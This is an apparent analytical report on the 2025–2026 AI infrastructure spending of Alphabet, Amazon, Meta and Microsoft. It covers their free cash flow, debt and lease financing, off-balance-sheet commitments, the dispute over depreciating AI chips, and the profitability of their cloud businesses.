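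Planned spending for 2026 grew during the year. In February, Angelo (2026) reported that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet nearly $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Including Microsoft, Angelo's total was more than $630 billion. By October, Amazon's plan was about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Rijo calculates that Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, which implies $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects spending of about $170 billion, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). The four plans now total between $720 billion and $740 billion.

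Forecasts for 2027 are higher again but less certain. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected $300 billion for Alphabet but doesn't say whose forecast it is, and Alphabet has put off giving details until its fourth-quarter results. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an S&P Global analyst expects total spending on technology infrastructure to be $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2027 at about $1.1 trillion and shows spending staying near that level until 2030. Such forecasts change quickly, and analysts' average estimate for Meta's 2026 spending rose by more than $14 billion between April and October.

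### What the money buys

Alphabet told investors in 2025 that about 60% of its capital expenditure went on servers, which contain the AI chips and memory, and about 40% on data centres and network equipment.

Much of what Alphabet has bought isn't yet in use. Its assets under construction or awaiting installation rose from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $145.3 billion nine months later (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). The increase equals about half of Alphabet's capital expenditure over the same period. That half has reduced Alphabet's cash but not yet its profit, because depreciation on it hasn't begun.

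Some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices, particularly for memory chips. If servers make up 60% of a company's capital expenditure and more expensive components raise server prices by 10%, the company spends 6% more for the same computing capacity. The published totals do not separate price from quantity, so when capital expenditure doubles, capacity may grow by much less.

Not all of the spending is for AI. By Platformonomics' measure, AWS accounted for $96.5 billion, or 72%, of Amazon's $134.7 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. The remaining $38 billion paid for things like warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. AWS also runs websites, databases and other ordinary computing, and Alphabet's servers support Search and YouTube as well as its AI models. None of the companies discloses exactly how much goes to AI.

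Comparing 2025 with 2023, before the increase began, gives a rough estimate of AI's share of capital spending. Vanguard shows total spending of $154 billion in 2023 and $416 billion in 2025. If spending would have stayed at the 2023 level without generative AI, then AI accounts for the additional $262 billion, or about 63% of the 2025 total. The true share could be lower, because ordinary spending would probably have grown too, or higher, because the companies may have moved money from older uses to AI. Amazon attributes most of its latest increase to AI.

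Part of this money becomes profit at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia earned about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, a net margin of roughly 56%. Three years earlier its net income was $4.4 billion. Nvidia has attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies. If the four companies supplied half of Nvidia's net income, they contributed about $60 billion, or 14% of their capital expenditure in 2025. The real figure depends on how many of Nvidia's sales to other firms serve the four indirectly, and on how far Alphabet and Amazon replace Nvidia's chips with their own.

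### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the $24.0 billion of a year earlier. It rose from 23% of revenue to 40%, and from 49% of operating cash flow to 121%. It was $12.2 billion more than the operating income of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube.

Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure rose and operating cash flow fell. Operating cash flow fell by 13%, although operating income rose by 30%, because working capital rose. Working capital is the money tied up in unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items, minus the bills the company has yet to pay. The table separates the effects in billions of dollars, based on the cash flow figures in Rijo.

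| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow before working capital | 44.6 | 59.7 | +15.1 |
| Change in working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 | −21.2 |
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 | −6.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 24.0 | 51.4 | −27.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 | −33.5 |

If working capital had changed as it did a year earlier, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion, half of the 2025 figure but still positive. The largest outflow within working capital was a $7.8 billion increase in "other assets". Unpaid customer bills reduced cash by another $3.9 billion, income taxes by $3.7 billion and inventory by $3.2 billion. Accrued expenses (costs recorded but not yet paid) reduced cash by $1.2 billion, after adding $8.1 billion a year earlier.

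Some of this outflow should reverse when customers pay their bills and Alphabet sells the AI systems in its inventory, although a growing hardware business will have more unpaid customer bills and more inventory. Legal costs may also have contributed, because the European fine that Alphabet recorded in the 2025 quarter would have raised accrued expenses if it was still unpaid. Alphabet's latest quarterly report also records a $5.2 billion payment of a separate European fine over Android (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

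Alphabet's cash shortfall looks less dramatic over the first nine months of 2026 as a whole, when operating cash flow grew 13% to $127.1 billion and covered 96% of capital expenditure. Free cash flow was about −$4.8 billion. It is still trending downward, because quarterly capital expenditure rose from $35.7 billion to $51.4 billion during the year and Alphabet plans a larger increase in the fourth quarter.

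### Amazon and Meta

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to −$42.4 billion in the following twelve months. Operating cash flow rose by 29% to $168.3 billion, according to Amazon, but purchases of property and equipment, after proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion to about $211 billion. That was 125% of operating cash flow and roughly 26% of revenue.

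Meta's shortfall is smaller, but it spends the most of the four relative to revenue. Its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 54% of revenue. Xinhua reported free cash flow of −$2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. These figures imply that operating cash flow rose from about $30 billion to about $32.8 billion, while capital expenditure grew by 80%.

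Meta's legal settlement explains little of this decline in free cash flow, because the company will pay it over ten years. Before the settlement, second-quarter free cash flow had fallen to $784 million, from $8.5 billion a year earlier. The yearly payments will reduce future free cash flow.

### Leases, definitions and Microsoft's positive cash flow

The companies record leased equipment differently, which affects capital expenditure and free cash flow. An operating lease is ordinary rent. A finance lease transfers most of the use or value of an asset to the company renting it, so that company records an asset and a debt as if it had bought the asset with a loan.

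If Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each obtained a $10 billion data centre through a finance lease and repaid $1 billion of the principal in the first year, they would report different capital expenditure under the definitions that Epoch AI describes. Microsoft would include the full $10 billion when the lease begins. Meta would include only the $1 billion repayment. Alphabet would include nothing, because it counts only cash purchases. With an operating lease, none of them would report capital expenditure, and the rent would reduce operating cash flow each year.

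Meta and Microsoft also calculate free cash flow differently. Meta says it subtracts lease repayments because it needs the equipment whether it buys or leases it. Microsoft subtracts only cash purchases. The lease in the example would therefore raise Microsoft's capital expenditure by $10 billion but reduce its free cash flow only by the interest.

Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of assets through finance leases in 2025, a quarter of its capital expenditure. Leases do not fully explain why it was in a stronger position than Amazon. Microsoft's operating cash flow that year was $160.5 billion, so it would have had more than $40 billion left if it had paid for everything at once, including the leased assets. Amazon would have had less than $5 billion left on the same basis.

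Microsoft has less cash to spare in 2026. Its capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in July to September, or 49% of revenue. This was less than analysts had predicted, because other firms delivered some data-centre capacity late. The company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, but Hood still expects positive free cash flow in the fiscal year to June 2027, according to Herrera.

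### How the companies fill the gap

A company whose capital expenditure exceeds its operating cash flow can spend its savings, raise money or arrange for someone else to own the assets. Each choice affects later profits differently.

| Method | Later cost | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Interest, which lowers net income but not operating income | Full debt appears |
| New shares | No interest, but profit is divided among more shares | Appears as equity |
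| Ending buybacks | No new cost, but the number of shares no longer falls | No debt |
| Finance lease | Depreciation and interest | Asset and debt appear when the lease begins |
| Operating lease | Rent, which lowers operating income | Asset and liability appear when the lease begins |
| Jointly owned data centre | Rent, and possibly payments under guarantees | The building and its financing can stay off |

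Alphabet has borrowed the most in the shortest time. *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the company's debt had risen from $16 billion to $100 billion. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. An earlier 100-year bond drew orders for ten times the amount available. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, $100 billion of debt costs $5 billion a year, or about 3% of Alphabet's operating income at its recent pace. Alphabet can therefore afford this borrowing, but it must repay lenders whether or not the data centres earn money.

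Alphabet also sold shares. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and it received $12.4 billion from new stock in the third quarter. Operating cash flow covered nearly all of Alphabet's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. The share sale was many times larger than the shortfall, so most of the money is available for later spending, including Alphabet's commitments to Anthropic. The technology analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, therefore overstated the change so far when he concluded that Alphabet was paying for AI with its shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

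By ending share buybacks, Meta has freed about as much cash as its increase in capital expenditure has used. Meta spent $22.9 billion on its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, according to Meta (2026). Its capital expenditure rose by $20.2 billion between those periods. Shareholders lose the benefit of buybacks offsetting the new shares that Meta gives its employees. Alphabet also bought back no shares in the third quarter.

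Meta also borrowed, raising $29.9 billion in late 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt almost tripled in 18 months, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. Meta still had free cash flow of $13.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and its cash and securities grew from $81.6 billion to $90.3 billion, so most of the borrowed money did not cover an immediate shortfall. In January 2027 it will create a class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money or pay for acquisitions without weakening existing shareholders' voting control.

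Amazon has fewer ways to save cash than Alphabet or Meta because it pays no dividend and had already stopped buying back shares in 2022. It had a shortfall of $42.4 billion over twelve months, and it depends more than they do on borrowing and existing cash. It sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025.

### Meta's Louisiana data centre

Meta has also moved a large project, the Hyperion data centres in Louisiana, into a separate company. Meta owns 20% of this $27 billion vehicle and outside investors own the rest, according to Platformonomics. Meta contributed assets and will lease the buildings. It has also promised to protect the other investors' returns if it does not renew the lease.

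If Meta had built the project alone, it would have spent as much as $27 billion more on capital expenditure over several years and then recorded depreciation. Instead, it avoids most of the initial payment and records rent as an operating cost. The rent has to cover the investors' return as well as construction costs, so the arrangement may reduce Meta's profits more over time than building with borrowed money would.

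The vehicle stays off Meta's balance sheet only if Meta does not control it. Whether it does is debatable, because Meta uses the buildings and bears part of the loss if it leaves. According to Platformonomics, Meta's auditor did not entirely agree with Meta on this point, although it did approve the accounts. This guarantee matters most if demand for AI computing falls, because Meta would then be most likely to leave.

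In 2025 Meta also paid $2.4 billion for assets it was holding for sale and received $2.6 billion from a venture, probably in connection with this project. Neither amount is part of Meta's reported capital expenditure or free cash flow.

### Commitments that have not reached the balance sheet

A signed lease does not appear on a company's balance sheet until it begins. Alphabet's total for leases signed but not yet begun rose from $58.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $130.5 billion nine months later. The leases are mostly for data centres and energy infrastructure, start between 2026 and 2031 and last for up to 26 years. As they begin, Alphabet will record assets and liabilities, and the rent will add to its costs.

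Purchase commitments are even larger. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had contracts to buy $811 billion of goods and services (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). By the end of September the total was $924.4 billion, more than twice Alphabet's 2025 revenue. The total includes video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, so not all of it is AI spending. Alphabet does not owe the money until the suppliers deliver, but the contracts leave it less room to cut spending if demand is weaker than expected.

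Alphabet also supports data centres that it neither owns nor rents. A developer that builds for a young AI company may struggle to borrow, because lenders doubt that the tenant can pay the rent for ten years or more. Alphabet makes the loan cheaper by promising to cover the payments if the tenant defaults, in which case it can use the data centre itself or sublet it. These backstops grew from $16.9 billion to $48.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sean adds $27.7 billion of backstops that Alphabet has agreed to provide later and $22.8 billion of guarantees, mainly for power equipment, for a total of $98.5 billion.

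Alphabet pays nothing under a backstop unless a tenant fails, and it can recover part of the cost by using the space. The total is therefore its maximum exposure, and its expected loss is lower. However, a fall in demand for AI computing would hurt all the tenants, and many could fail at the same time. Alphabet would then take over data centres when its own had spare capacity.

Some of the companies that Alphabet supports are also its customers. Crux AI, a computing venture in which Alphabet holds a minority stake alongside the investment firm Blackstone, is due to receive $10.0 billion of the future backstops. According to Rijo, it has also signed a $16.8 billion contract that Google includes in its backlog. If Crux AI ran into financial trouble, Alphabet could lose expected revenue, the value of its stake and the money it had guaranteed.

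## Does reported depreciation understate the cost of AI hardware?

The four companies report far less depreciation than they now spend on AI hardware, mostly because much of the hardware is new or not yet in use. That part of the gap will close over several years even if every assumed useful life proves correct. It is also disputed whether AI chips will last the five or six years that the companies mostly assume. A three-year life would have reduced Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 by about 8%.

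### Why depreciation lags behind spending

Depreciation builds up over several years of purchases. If capital expenditure grows at a yearly rate g and the company spreads each purchase evenly over a useful life of L years, the ratio is:

depreciation ÷ capex = (1/L) × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)^(L−1)]

Each term in the brackets is one year's purchases as a fraction of the latest year's. If spending doubles every year and the equipment has a six-year life, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. They add up to 1.97, and a sixth of that is 33% of the latest year's purchases. The table gives the result for other equipment lives and growth rates, including Epoch AI's estimate of 72% a year.

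| Useful life | No growth | 20% a year | 72% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 100% | 84% | 64% | 58% |
| Four years | 100% | 78% | 53% | 47% |
| Five years | 100% | 72% | 45% | 39% |
| Six years | 100% | 67% | 38% | 33% |

A longer life postpones the expense but does not reduce it. The postponement matters most while spending is growing quickly, as it is now.

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, only 16% of its capital expenditure. The formula gives 33% because it assumes that everything lasts six years and enters service as soon as the company pays for it. Alphabet's own purchases show how much each assumption matters. The company spent about $364 billion on property and equipment between the start of 2021 and September 2026:

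| Assumption | Quarterly depreciation | Share of third-quarter capex |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is in use and lasts six years | $15.2bn | 30% |
| The same, without the $145.3bn not yet in service | $9.1bn | 18% |
| Reported | $8.4bn | 16% |

Unfinished data centres and uninstalled equipment therefore explain most of the difference. Buildings explain the rest, because Alphabet depreciates them over much longer periods than servers. The last step somewhat understates the effect of buildings, because the reported figure also includes depreciation on those that Alphabet finished before 2021.

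Depreciation is already rising quickly. Alphabet's grew 49% over the year to the third quarter, according to Rijo, less than half as fast as its capital expenditure. Amazon's grew 31% in 2025, to $41.9 billion, and 37% in the last quarter, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of AMAZON COM INC*. Depreciation and amortisation rose faster at AWS, from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion two years later, or from 11% of AWS sales to 19%, based on figures in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

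Depreciation will rise much further. If Alphabet held its capital expenditure at the third-quarter level for six years and kept spending 60% of it on servers, depreciation on servers alone would reach about $31 billion a quarter, nearly four times the company's total depreciation now. Revenue would have to grow considerably over those years to keep the operating margin where it is.

### Changes in useful life since 2020

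The next table lists the companies' changes to the useful lives of their servers and network equipment, along with the first-year effect each company disclosed, in billions of dollars. The last row covers buildings.

| Company | From | Change | Operating income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers from three years to four | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| | January 2022 | Servers from four to five, network equipment from five to six | +3.6 | +2.8 |
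| | January 2024 | Servers from five to six | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment from six to five | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Alphabet | January 2021 | Servers from three to four, some network equipment from three to five | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| | January 2023 | Servers from four to six, some network equipment from five to six | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| Meta | January 2023 | Servers to five | +1.5 (forecast) | – |
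| | January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment to 5.5 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers from three to four, network equipment from two to four | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment from four to six | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| | July 2026 | Data centres and offices from 15 to 25 | Minimal | Minimal |

Until 2025, every change to server lives in the table raised profit, so some of the recovery after 2022 came from accounting. Longer server lives accounted for $3.7 billion of the $5.1 billion rise in Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2023, and for $3.9 billion of Alphabet's $9.5 billion rise in 2023. At Amazon, they accounted for only a tenth of the $31.7 billion rise in 2024.

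Alphabet had forecast a saving of about $3.4 billion for 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google increases server life to six years will save billions of dollars*. The forecast covered only equipment already in service at the end of 2022, while the $3.9 billion that Alphabet later reported also included equipment bought in 2023.

In January 2025 Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates equipment, while Meta extended its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The cost of the change grew as Amazon bought more equipment, from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $500 million in the fourth. Meta's extension added 1.5 percentage points to its 2025 operating margin, which fell from 42.2% to 41.4%. Without the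 extension, it would have fallen to 40.0%.

AWS and Meta could both be right despite their opposite decisions, because AWS rents chips to customers who can go to a competitor with newer ones, while Meta can move an older chip from training models to ranking ads. But the decisions show how much discretion management has in setting server lives. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists no change to server lives taking effect in 2026 and gives Microsoft's current range as two to six years.

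Microsoft's 2026 change applies to buildings and affects capital expenditure more than profit. Accountants usually treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, commonly 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's new data-centre leases will become operating leases, which capital expenditure excludes. Microsoft (2026) therefore lowered its forecast of 2026 capital expenditure to about $175 billion, although it does not plan to invest less.

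### Michael Burry's charge

Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, accused the large cloud companies in November 2025 of inflating their profits by depreciating their equipment over too many years. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimate that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would overstate profit by 20.8% at Meta and 26.9% at Oracle.

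Nvidia used to introduce a new generation of AI chips about every two years and now does so every year. Each generation does more work for the same money and electricity, so Burry thinks a chip loses its economic value after two or three years. If he is right, a company that spreads the cost over six years would record too little expense while the chip generates most of its revenue, and too much later.

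Burry's estimate averages $59 billion a year, or about 14% of the four companies' combined operating income in 2025. But the estimate also covers Oracle and other firms, and profits will probably be higher in the years it covers. *The Economist* had earlier calculated that depreciating servers over three years would reduce the annual pre-tax profit of the four companies and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year life would double the effect. Burry's figure is larger partly because it applies to later years, when the companies will own much more equipment.

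Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg cites, goes further and puts the economic life of an AI chip at one or two years. He argues that demand for older chips is high only because AI companies sell computing to users below cost, with investors covering the difference. If so, today's demand for older chips is weak evidence of what those chips will earn once the subsidies end.

### The replies

According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) over four to six years, based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily customers use them. Both sides had a financial interest in the dispute, since long lives make Nvidia's chips look cheaper per year of use and Burry was betting against AI stocks.

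At the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft's results offer some support, as the company reported in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. But better software can also run on new chips, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between old and new. Microsoft also reported that its own latest chip, Maia 200, delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres.

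The claim of fraud is the weakest part of Burry's charge. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under US rules, an asset's useful life depends on the company's plans for it and can differ from how long the asset physically works. The estimate must be acceptable to auditors. If new information changes the estimate, the company adjusts future depreciation but does not correct past accounts. The original estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

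Usvyatsky also makes a stronger version of the criticism, which is that Amazon and Alphabet failed to reconsider their estimates as their equipment changed. When the companies extended the estimated lives of their servers between 2022 and 2024, most of those servers ran on ordinary processors. They then applied the same lives to fleets with a growing share of AI chips. Usvyatsky expects companies that depreciate servers over six years to follow Amazon and shorten that period.

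In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst, Cooper (2026) considers the assumed lives reasonable, partly because chips have resale value. Companies depreciate only the part of the cost that they don't expect to recover by selling the asset. A firm that expects to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years should therefore record $8,000 of depreciation a year, not $13,333. A firm that expects to keep the chip for six years, until it is worthless, records $6,667 a year, which is only a sixth less even though the assumed life is twice as long.

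Cooper also argues that managers have reason to estimate useful lives realistically, because an estimate that is too long eventually produces a visible loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early. This incentive seems weaker than Cooper suggests, because the loss can come years after the benefit to earnings and companies often ask investors to disregard such charges as unusual.

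Cooper instead criticizes two accounting rules. International standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over that part's own life, but US standards do not. Suppose equipment costs $100 million, of which $60 million is chips that last four years and $40 million is power and cooling equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating them separately gives an expense of $19 million a year for the first four years. Using a single average life of 6.4 years gives $15.6 million, so reported profits are higher in the early years even though both methods use the same estimates of how long each part lasts.

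The other rule concerns changes of estimate, which affect only future years. If a company bought $12 billion of servers, its yearly depreciation in billions of dollars would be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years from the start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Six years from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extended from four to six after year 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
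| Cut from six to four after year 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When a company extends the useful life of servers it already owns, the yearly depreciation expense falls below what either the old or the new life would have produced from the start. The extensions of 2022 to 2024 therefore raised profits by more than a six-year life alone would justify, and this extra benefit fades as the companies replace the older servers. When a company shortens the useful life, the expense that earlier years avoided falls in one year. If several companies did this at the same time, their profits would suddenly fall by more than their businesses had worsened.

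### How long AI chips last

An AI chip can fail, or it can keep working after it has stopped earning enough to justify the electricity and space it uses. Evidence about how long chips work before failing does not show how long they are worth running, or vice versa.

Physical failures are frequent but don't suggest that chips last only two or three years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, problems with the chips caused nearly 60% of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. That is one fault for roughly every 67 chips, or about 10% of the chips a year if no chip failed twice. Engineers can fix many such faults, but even if each had destroyed a chip, about half the chips would still work after six years if the failure rate stayed constant. According to Usvyatsky, continuous training probably wears chips out faster than answering users' requests,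 and stable cooling reduces failures.

Retirement dates suggest that chips can stay useful for a long time. Microsoft withdrew Azure machines built on Nvidia's V100 chip in September 2025, more than seven years after first offering them. Some of those chips must have been added after the launch, so they were in use for less time. Nvidia also released new chips more slowly when the V100 was current. The V100's record is hard to reconcile with Jarc's figure of one or two years, but it doesn't show that a chip bought in 2026 will last as long as the V100 did.

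Prices are a better guide to how long the hardware can earn money. By its third year, an H100 system could sell for less than half the price of a new one, according to National Law Review. After three years, a company that depreciates hardware over six years still has half the original cost on its books, and one that uses four years has a quarter. A resale price just under half would be close to the six-year schedule, while a price nearer a quarter would support four years. Rental prices have fallen too. In June 2025, AWS cut the price of machines with H100 and older A100 chips by up to 45%.

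Both kinds of price depend on how scarce computing is. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that demand still exceeded its capacity, and when capacity is short, customers pay even for old chips. A glut would lower what those chips earn, even if the chips worked as well as before. Alphabet's annual report, under *Item 1A Risk Factors*, lists expected technological advances as one factor that could change how long its equipment remains useful.

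A six-year life can also be correct while profits are still too high in the early years. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $15,000 in its first year after electricity and other running costs, and 30% less each year after that. In thousands of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before depreciation | 15.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
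| Depreciation over six years | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Profit | 8.3 | 3.8 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −4.1 |

The owner should keep running this chip for all six years, because it always earns more than its running costs. But three-quarters of the earnings come in the first three years, when the owner records only half of the depreciation. A company that doubles its purchases every year owns mostly young chips, so its accounts mainly show the profitable years. US rules allow companies to record more of the expense early, according to National Law Review, but large cloud companies generally record equal amounts each year.

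Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that US companies write equipment down only if the undiscounted future cash they expect from it is less than its book value. They usually apply this test to groups of assets, so old chips can lose most of their market value without a write-down if the rest of the group earns enough.

Rajgopal rebuilt Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can learn. Meta was the easiest case because it does not rent computing to others and has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has. Rajgopal concludes that the fact that chips still work does not prove either that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough, and wants companies to publish information that would let investors check both. Sean notes that the companies currently report servers and network equipment together, with no separate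 line for AI chips.

Rajgopal also distinguishes depreciation from the spending a company needs to keep its position. If computing becomes cheaper, replacing an old chip's output costs less than the chip did. But a company whose rivals all buy faster chips may have to spend more than its depreciation to keep its customers. Depreciation would not show that extra spending even if the company estimated its chips' useful lives correctly.

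### What shorter lives would do to Alphabet's profit

A rough calculation of how much shorter server lives would have reduced Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 needs several assumptions:

- Servers made up 60% of capital expenditure in every year since 2020, the share that Alphabet gave in 2025.
- Each server entered service six months after Alphabet paid for it, so purchases after March 2026 do not count.
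- Alphabet used the shorter life from the start, and old servers have no resale value.

The calculation multiplies the purchases within the chosen life by 60% and divides by the number of quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Server life | Cost of servers still depreciating | Quarterly depreciation of servers | Operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years (current) | 171 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 31.8% |
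| Five years | 157 | 7.9 | 39.8 | 31.2% |
| Four years | 141 | 8.8 | 38.9 | 30.5% |
| Three years | 122 | 10.2 | 37.5 | 29.4% |

A four-year server life would have reduced operating income by $1.7 billion, or 4%, and a three-year life by $3.1 billion, or 8%. The estimate for six years is plausible, since it leaves $1.3 billion of the reported $8.4 billion for buildings and other assets. The calculation applies the shorter life to all of Alphabet's servers, so the effect would be smaller if only AI servers wear out sooner.

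The effect of assuming a shorter server life will grow as new equipment enters service. If every server Alphabet had bought by the end of September 2026 were already in use, a three-year life would cost about $5 billion a quarter, or 12% of the same operating income. Actually switching from six years to three would cost more at first, because Alphabet would also have to write off roughly $15 billion of remaining value on servers more than three years old.

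## Has AI made the cloud businesses more profitable?

AWS and Google Cloud together earned $28.9 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and both had higher margins. Microsoft's cloud business also earned more, but its gross margin fell. AI drove much of the recent growth at all three. A large part of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which these cloud companies help fund.

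### How a cloud business earns money from AI

The simplest source of AI revenue is renting out chips, by the hour or under multiyear contracts. Depreciation, power and space cost about the same however many hours a chip is rented, so profit depends on how many hours the company can sell. Suppose a chip costs $14,000 a year to own and run and rents for $3 an hour. It brings in about $23,700 a year at a 41% margin if customers rent it for 90% of the year, but only $15,800 at an 11% margin if they rent it for 60%.

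Cloud companies also sell access to AI models, usually charging by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. AWS does this through a service called Bedrock and Microsoft through Foundry. The seller pays for the computing and, if another firm developed the model, usually pays that firm too. Google also sells its own Gemini models, for which it pays no outside developer.

Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, Trainium and the TPU, and mostly rent them out through their clouds. Google has also begun to sell complete systems. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call. A company usually records all the revenue from a hardware sale on delivery but records rental revenue over years, so hardware sales can make a cloud business's growth less steady.

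AI customers also buy ordinary storage and computing. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, runs other software and searches databases, and much of that work happens on conventional processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that revenue from core computing and storage was growing at its fastest rate in several years, the Russian site ServerNews reported in *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026). Counting only AI products would therefore miss some of the revenue that AI brings in.

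### AWS and Google Cloud since 2022

The table gives the results of both businesses in billions of dollars, based on the companies' annual and quarterly reports.

| Period | AWS revenue | AWS operating income | AWS margin | Google Cloud revenue | Google Cloud operating income | Google Cloud margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80.1 | 22.8 | 28.5% | 26.3 | −1.9 | −7.3% |
| 2023 | 90.8 | 24.6 | 27.1% | 33.1 | 1.7 | 5.2% |
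| 2024 | 107.6 | 39.8 | 37.0% | 43.2 | 6.1 | 14.1% |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 58.7 | 13.9 | 23.7% |
| July–September 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 34.6% | 15.2 | 3.6 | 23.7% |
| July–September 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.7% | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement in AWS's margin came in 2024, and AI probably explains little of it. Revenue grew 19% that year while costs grew only 2%, and costs would probably have grown faster if AWS had been rapidly adding AI hardware. Depreciating servers over a longer period helped. Amazon reported a $3.2 billion benefit from this change for 2024, which would account for three of the ten percentage points by which AWS's margin rose if AWS received all of it. In 2025, when AI spending rose sharply, AWS's costs grew slightly faster than its revenue and the margin fell.

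The 2026 rise in AWS's margin looks more like an effect of AI, because revenue growth sped up at the same time. AWS's revenue grew 20% in 2025 and 39% in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon said was the fastest growth in nearly five years. Part of the four-point rise in margin may be due to severance costs that Amazon recorded a year earlier, which lowered the margin used for comparison. If a third of those costs fell on AWS, its margin in the 2025 quarter would have been about 36% without them, and the increase would have been closer to two points.

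Google Cloud has changed far more since 2022, when it lost money. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 63% to $20 billion and its operating income was $6.6 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. Pichai reported revenue growth of 82% in the second quarter. Xinhua reported that revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, driven by demand for AI infrastructure and software.

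AWS and Google Cloud each kept nearly half of their additional revenue as operating income. Over the year to the third quarter, AWS added $13.0 billion in revenue and $6.4 billion in operating income, while Google Cloud added $15.6 billion and $7.5 billion. Google Cloud's operating income rose by more than Alphabet's total operating income, which increased by about $5.9 billion excluding the European fine.

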